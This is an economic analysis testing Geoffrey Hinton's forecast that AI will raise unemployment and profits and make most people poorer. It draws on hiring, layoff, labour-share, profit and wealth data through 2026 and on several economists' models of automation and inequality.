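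The size of the American gap is also in some doubt. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some kinds of office work, but 19 per cent may be too high for the whole country, and nobody yet knows how much of the gap is due to AI.

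### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. In 2025 employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts it counted, or less than 5 per cent. By comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without announcing it.

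These figures rely on employers' own explanations, and employers have reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Doing so makes a chief executive appear to be modernising the company rather than dealing with weak sales or past over-hiring. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as the result of AI. It pointed out that output per worker should be growing faster if AI were replacing people on a large scale, and that it generally wasn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), finds that the first layoffs attributed to AI are mostly in finance and information technology, the industries most exposed to it, but also warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for cuts with other causes.

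The count could also be too low, because some employers will avoid mentioning AI, which customers and staff dislike, and others will leave vacancies unfilled instead of laying people off. Unemployment claims are harder to manipulate than press releases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California claims by Hyman and others, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI. So far, employers have announced too few layoffs to support Hinton's forecast, but the count is so unreliable that it is only weak evidence against it.

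### What the figures could miss

Reduced hiring is the most likely way for AI to deprive people of work without attracting attention. A graduate who can't find a first job may take a master's degree or work in a café instead, and so not be counted as unemployed or laid off. The harm may take years to emerge if such graduates never gain the experience that seems to protect older workers.

Employers can also cut hours instead of jobs, but the average private-sector week is slightly longer than it was in September 2025. Cutting it by one hour would reduce the amount of work by about 3 per cent, as much as cutting about four million jobs, without adding anyone to the unemployment figures. The average can rise even when hours fall in particular occupations, and it covers only people on a payroll. A freelance translator who has lost most of their clients still counts as employed if they did one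 hour of paid work in the survey week.

Departures from the labour force are harder to interpret, because the monthly totals do not show how many of the million people who left would have stayed if there had been better jobs. A bookkeeper who retires early at 60 because nobody is hiring looks much the same in these totals as one who had always planned to stop at that age. If AI were pushing many people out in this way, the share with a job should fall fastest among people who used to work in exposed occupations. The ADP records cannot show whether this has happened, because they track jobs at a fixed set of firms and not what people do after they leave.

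## Whether profits would soar and most people become poorer

The rest of Hinton's forecast is about profits and incomes, so low unemployment does not settle it. On The Diary Of A CEO in June 2025, he said that a big rise in productivity should make everybody better off in a society that "shared out things fairly". But he expected the people AI replaces to be worse off, and the companies that supply or use AI to be much better off. He concluded that the gap between rich and poor would grow, and warned that countries with a big gap become "very nasty societies".

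Hinton's argument is a good reason to expect a wider gap between rich and poor, but a weak reason to expect most people to become poorer. He leaves out customers, who would gain if prices fell, and workers who keep their jobs, who would lose only if their pay fell. Their pay could fall if workers replaced by AI competed for the remaining jobs.

### How far the labour share would have to fall

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers produce $10 million a year. The labour share is 60 per cent, so the workers earn $6 million in total, or $60,000 each. AI then raises output to $13 million, and the labour share falls to 50 per cent. The owners' income rises from $4 million to $6.5 million, but the workers' income also rises, from $6 million to $6.5 million. With output at $13 million, workers as a group become poorer only if the labour share falls below about 46 per cent, because 46 per cent of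 $13 million is about their original $6 million.

The less AI adds to output, the smaller the fall in labour's share of income needed to make workers poorer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu, the MIT economist, expects AI to raise GDP by only 1 to 1.5 per cent. He thinks companies will profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term. If output rose by 1.5 per cent, workers would be slightly worse off if their share fell from 60 to 59 per cent. Acemoglu can therefore worry about AI's "unequalizing" effects while rejecting the more drastic forecasts. His estimate may prove too low, because AI has been improving quickly and he accepts that near-human-level AI could bring huge gains.

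Most workers can also end up earning less even if workers' total pay rises. Suppose that, after AI arrives, ten of the 100 workers have very valuable skills and earn $200,000 each. The other ninety share the remaining $4.5 million, so they earn $50,000 each, a sixth less than before. Average pay has risen from $60,000 to $65,000 and nobody has lost a job, but 90 per cent of workers are poorer. AI could instead narrow pay gaps if it helped weaker workers catch up with the best.

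### Whether firms would keep the savings

Hinton assumes that a company using AI keeps what it saves. Suppose a consultancy charges $100 for a report that costs $90 to produce, and AI cuts the cost to $60. If its rivals don't have AI, it can still charge $100, and its profit rises from $10 to $40. Once its rivals have AI too, they can undercut each other and still make more than $10 per report. The price may end up near $70, where the profit is $10 again and customers get the whole $30 saving.

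Something like this seems to be happening to market research. In *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*, Jacobides (2026) quotes a consultancy's managing director as saying that some research projects now sell for a fifth or less of their old price. Jacobides expects companies to keep more of the gain when they have something rivals can't copy, such as a parts distributor's years of repair records linked to its stock system.

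Competition weakens Hinton's claims that profits will soar and most people will become poorer, because it limits profits and lowers prices, so everyone's pay buys more. But competition is weak in industries that a few firms dominate, and Acemoglu thinks the "enormous increase" in corporate power deserves more attention than it gets. Lower prices also do little to help a market researcher who has lost their job.

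### When machines lower wages

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analysed in 2019 how technology that replaces labour affects wages across an economy. A machine that can do everything a worker does is in effect an extra worker. At first, workers and machines share the existing buildings and equipment, so each adds less to output. Wages fall, and the owners of the buildings and equipment gain. High returns then attract investment, and wages recover as the amount of equipment catches up. Wages may not recover fully if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land.

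*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) gives another reason to doubt a full recovery. In its model, automation permanently raises the return on wealth, because people will save enough to pay for the additional machines only if they earn a higher return. This leaves less of the gain for wages, and the higher return goes to people who are already wealthy.

Korinek and Stiglitz also asked whether the winners could compensate the losers. They could in principle, because total output is higher, but in practice that depends on how much damage the necessary taxes do. A tax on windfalls, such as a rise in the value of land, does relatively little damage, because the land is there whether or not the government taxes it. Compensation is much harder across borders. If American software replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the US government has no obligation to make up the lost wages.

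### If machines could do everything

In December 2025, Trammell, the economist who disagreed with Imas about human performers, published *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that until now, inequality caused by saving has tended to correct itself. When rich people bought more hammers, each extra hammer earned less and the people who could use one earned more. In the extreme case they consider, robots can do all work and don't need anyone to use them, so they would go on earning as they multiply. Nearly all income would eventually go to the people who own them.

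Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and all wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because automation would raise company earnings far more than the value of ordinary houses. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The Gini coefficient for share ownership in the United States is already above 0.9, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

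Trammell and Patel also expect the gap to keep growing, because rich people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. They conclude that almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality would be a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the very rich. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but Trammell and Patel, citing Korinek and Stiglitz, say this stops working once machines can replace the workers.

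The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that the owners' share of income could plausibly rise from 30 per cent to 70 per cent, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. That would require either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that new machines stay worth buying no matter how many already exist. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it soon makes existing chips obsolete and investors have to recover the loss.

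Albrecht is persuasive about the extreme case, but Hinton's forecast does not depend on that case. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 30 per cent, workers as a group would be poorer unless output at least doubled.

Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as production still needs them. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax means a machine must earn 5 per cent before tax. Investors then buy fewer machines, and workers with less equipment produce less and earn less. This is a strong objection to taxing machines that help workers, but a weaker one to taxing machines that replace them, because having fewer of those could keep wages up, at least for a while.

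### Is it "the capitalist system"?

Taxes can change the result in the imaginary economy even if the technology stays the same. A 40 per cent tax on the owners' gain of $2.5 million a year would raise $1 million, enough to pay each of the 100 workers $10,000. The ninety workers whose pay had fallen to $50,000 would be back at $60,000, and the owners would still be $1.5 million better off than before AI. The economy would remain capitalist, though the tax might discourage some investment, which the example ignores.

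Wider share ownership or stronger labour law could have a similar effect, so Hinton's forecast is partly a prediction that governments will not do enough. He seems to accept that capitalist countries have a choice. On the podcast he said that "capitalism's done very well for us" but needs strong regulation, and he worried that companies might own the politicians who are supposed to regulate them.

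Acemoglu dislikes the word "capitalism" because it covers countries as different as Sweden, Egypt and the United States. He prefers to ask whether a country's rules spread power and opportunity or concentrate them. His disagreement with Hinton is partly about wording, since both men think institutions determine who gains. But Acemoglu wants to influence what companies build in the first place. He would like AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before, and he blames its current direction partly on critics' failure to offer "a reasonable alternative".

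A universal basic income would instead compensate people afterwards. When the podcast's host suggested one in June 2025, Hinton called it "a good start" because it "stops people starving". He also said that month that many people's dignity depends on their jobs, and in September he told the Financial Times that a basic income would not deal with "human dignity". This objection is serious, but it has no bearing on whether people become poorer, because someone who loses a job and receives the same income from the government has not lost money.

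Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if owners of capital come to receive all national income. A basic income would be hard to afford before then. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly three-quarters of current US corporate profits. Taxes on people who don't need the payment would recover some of that, but $1,000 a month is less than the official poverty line for someone living alone.

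### Profits since September 2025

American corporate profits have risen a great deal since Hinton's forecast. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts them at an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent from $3.59 trillion a year earlier. The economy grew by 6 per cent over the same period, before adjusting for inflation, so profits rose from 11.5 to 13.4 per cent of GDP.

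EconoTimes does not define its measure of profit, but official figures also show large increases. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* reports that annualized profits rose by $247 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports further increases of $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third.

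It is less clear that AI is responsible. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told EconoTimes that companies had kept more of the country's income because of weaker unions, dominant firms, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and lower interest costs. Several of these causes are much older than ChatGPT. Hinton's explanation can be right only if a good part of the increase came from companies that saved on wages by using AI.

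Companies that sell AI equipment can profit long before their customers do. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the seller records its profit immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. A boom in data centres therefore raises total profits for a time.

CoreWeave, a supplier that rents out computing power for AI, has not yet made money. Jacobides reports that the company more than doubled its revenue in the quarter to September 2026 and made an operating profit of $207 million, but its net interest costs were $846 million. The chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave and owns some of its shares, has agreed to buy some of the computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of costs at a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips therefore depends on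 Nvidia's own financial support.

Jacobides cites a BCG Institute estimate that planned data centres would need customers to spend about $2.6 trillion a year on AI by 2030, not counting China. Businesses would pay $1.8 trillion of it, including $940 billion on top of their existing technology budgets. If businesses can't earn or save that much by using AI, the suppliers' profits will not last.

AI shares fell in November 2026 after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November, and shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius rose by more than a fifth. President Trump, who had pressed for Huang's return, acknowledged that the fall in share prices had probably influenced him. Huang had resigned over reports about his personal conduct, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AI will be profitable, but it shows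 how quickly the wealth of AI's main beneficiaries can change.

### Pay and the labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the labour share in businesses outside farming at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The earlier figures in the table come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

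| Quarter | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Most of the fall happened before AI could have caused it. Phillips notes that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT was released. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and names AI only as a possible recent cause.

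The labour share has fallen faster lately. An index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by 1.6 per cent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which means the share dropped from roughly 53.3 to 52.4 per cent. That is about twice the average yearly fall since 2000. However, the share varies a lot from year to year, and the Bureau often revises it.

Employees' pay and benefits, a broader measure, also fell to a record low of 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of gross domestic income.

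These falls came close to making the average worker poorer. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. With that growth, hourly pay, measured in the prices of what businesses sell, would have fallen if the labour share had dropped below about 52.2 per cent. The share dropped to 52.4 per cent, so hourly pay rose by about 0.5 per cent, and workers received only about a quarter of the productivity gain.

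Workers' pay did slightly worse against consumer prices. Adjusted for those prices, average hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.3 per cent over 2025 but fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That fall is practically no change, but it is an average, so the median worker may have done worse.

### Household income and wealth

Median household income is the best test of whether most people have become poorer, but the Census Bureau doesn't publish each year's figures until the following September. The figures published in September 2026 cover 2025, and two-thirds of that year had passed before Hinton gave his interview. The Bureau will not publish figures for 2026, the first full year after the forecast, until September 2027.

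The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1 per cent of American households owned about 23 per cent of the country's wealth in 1989 and nearly 32 per cent in the autumn of 2025. Most of that increase also came before ChatGPT. A further rise would fit the forecast that a few people will become much richer, but rich households own so many shares that their portion of the country's wealth tends to follow the stock market. A crash in AI shares would reduce that portion without making anyone else better off. The Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates take nearly three months to appear, so they will not reflect any effect of November's fall until the spring of 2027.
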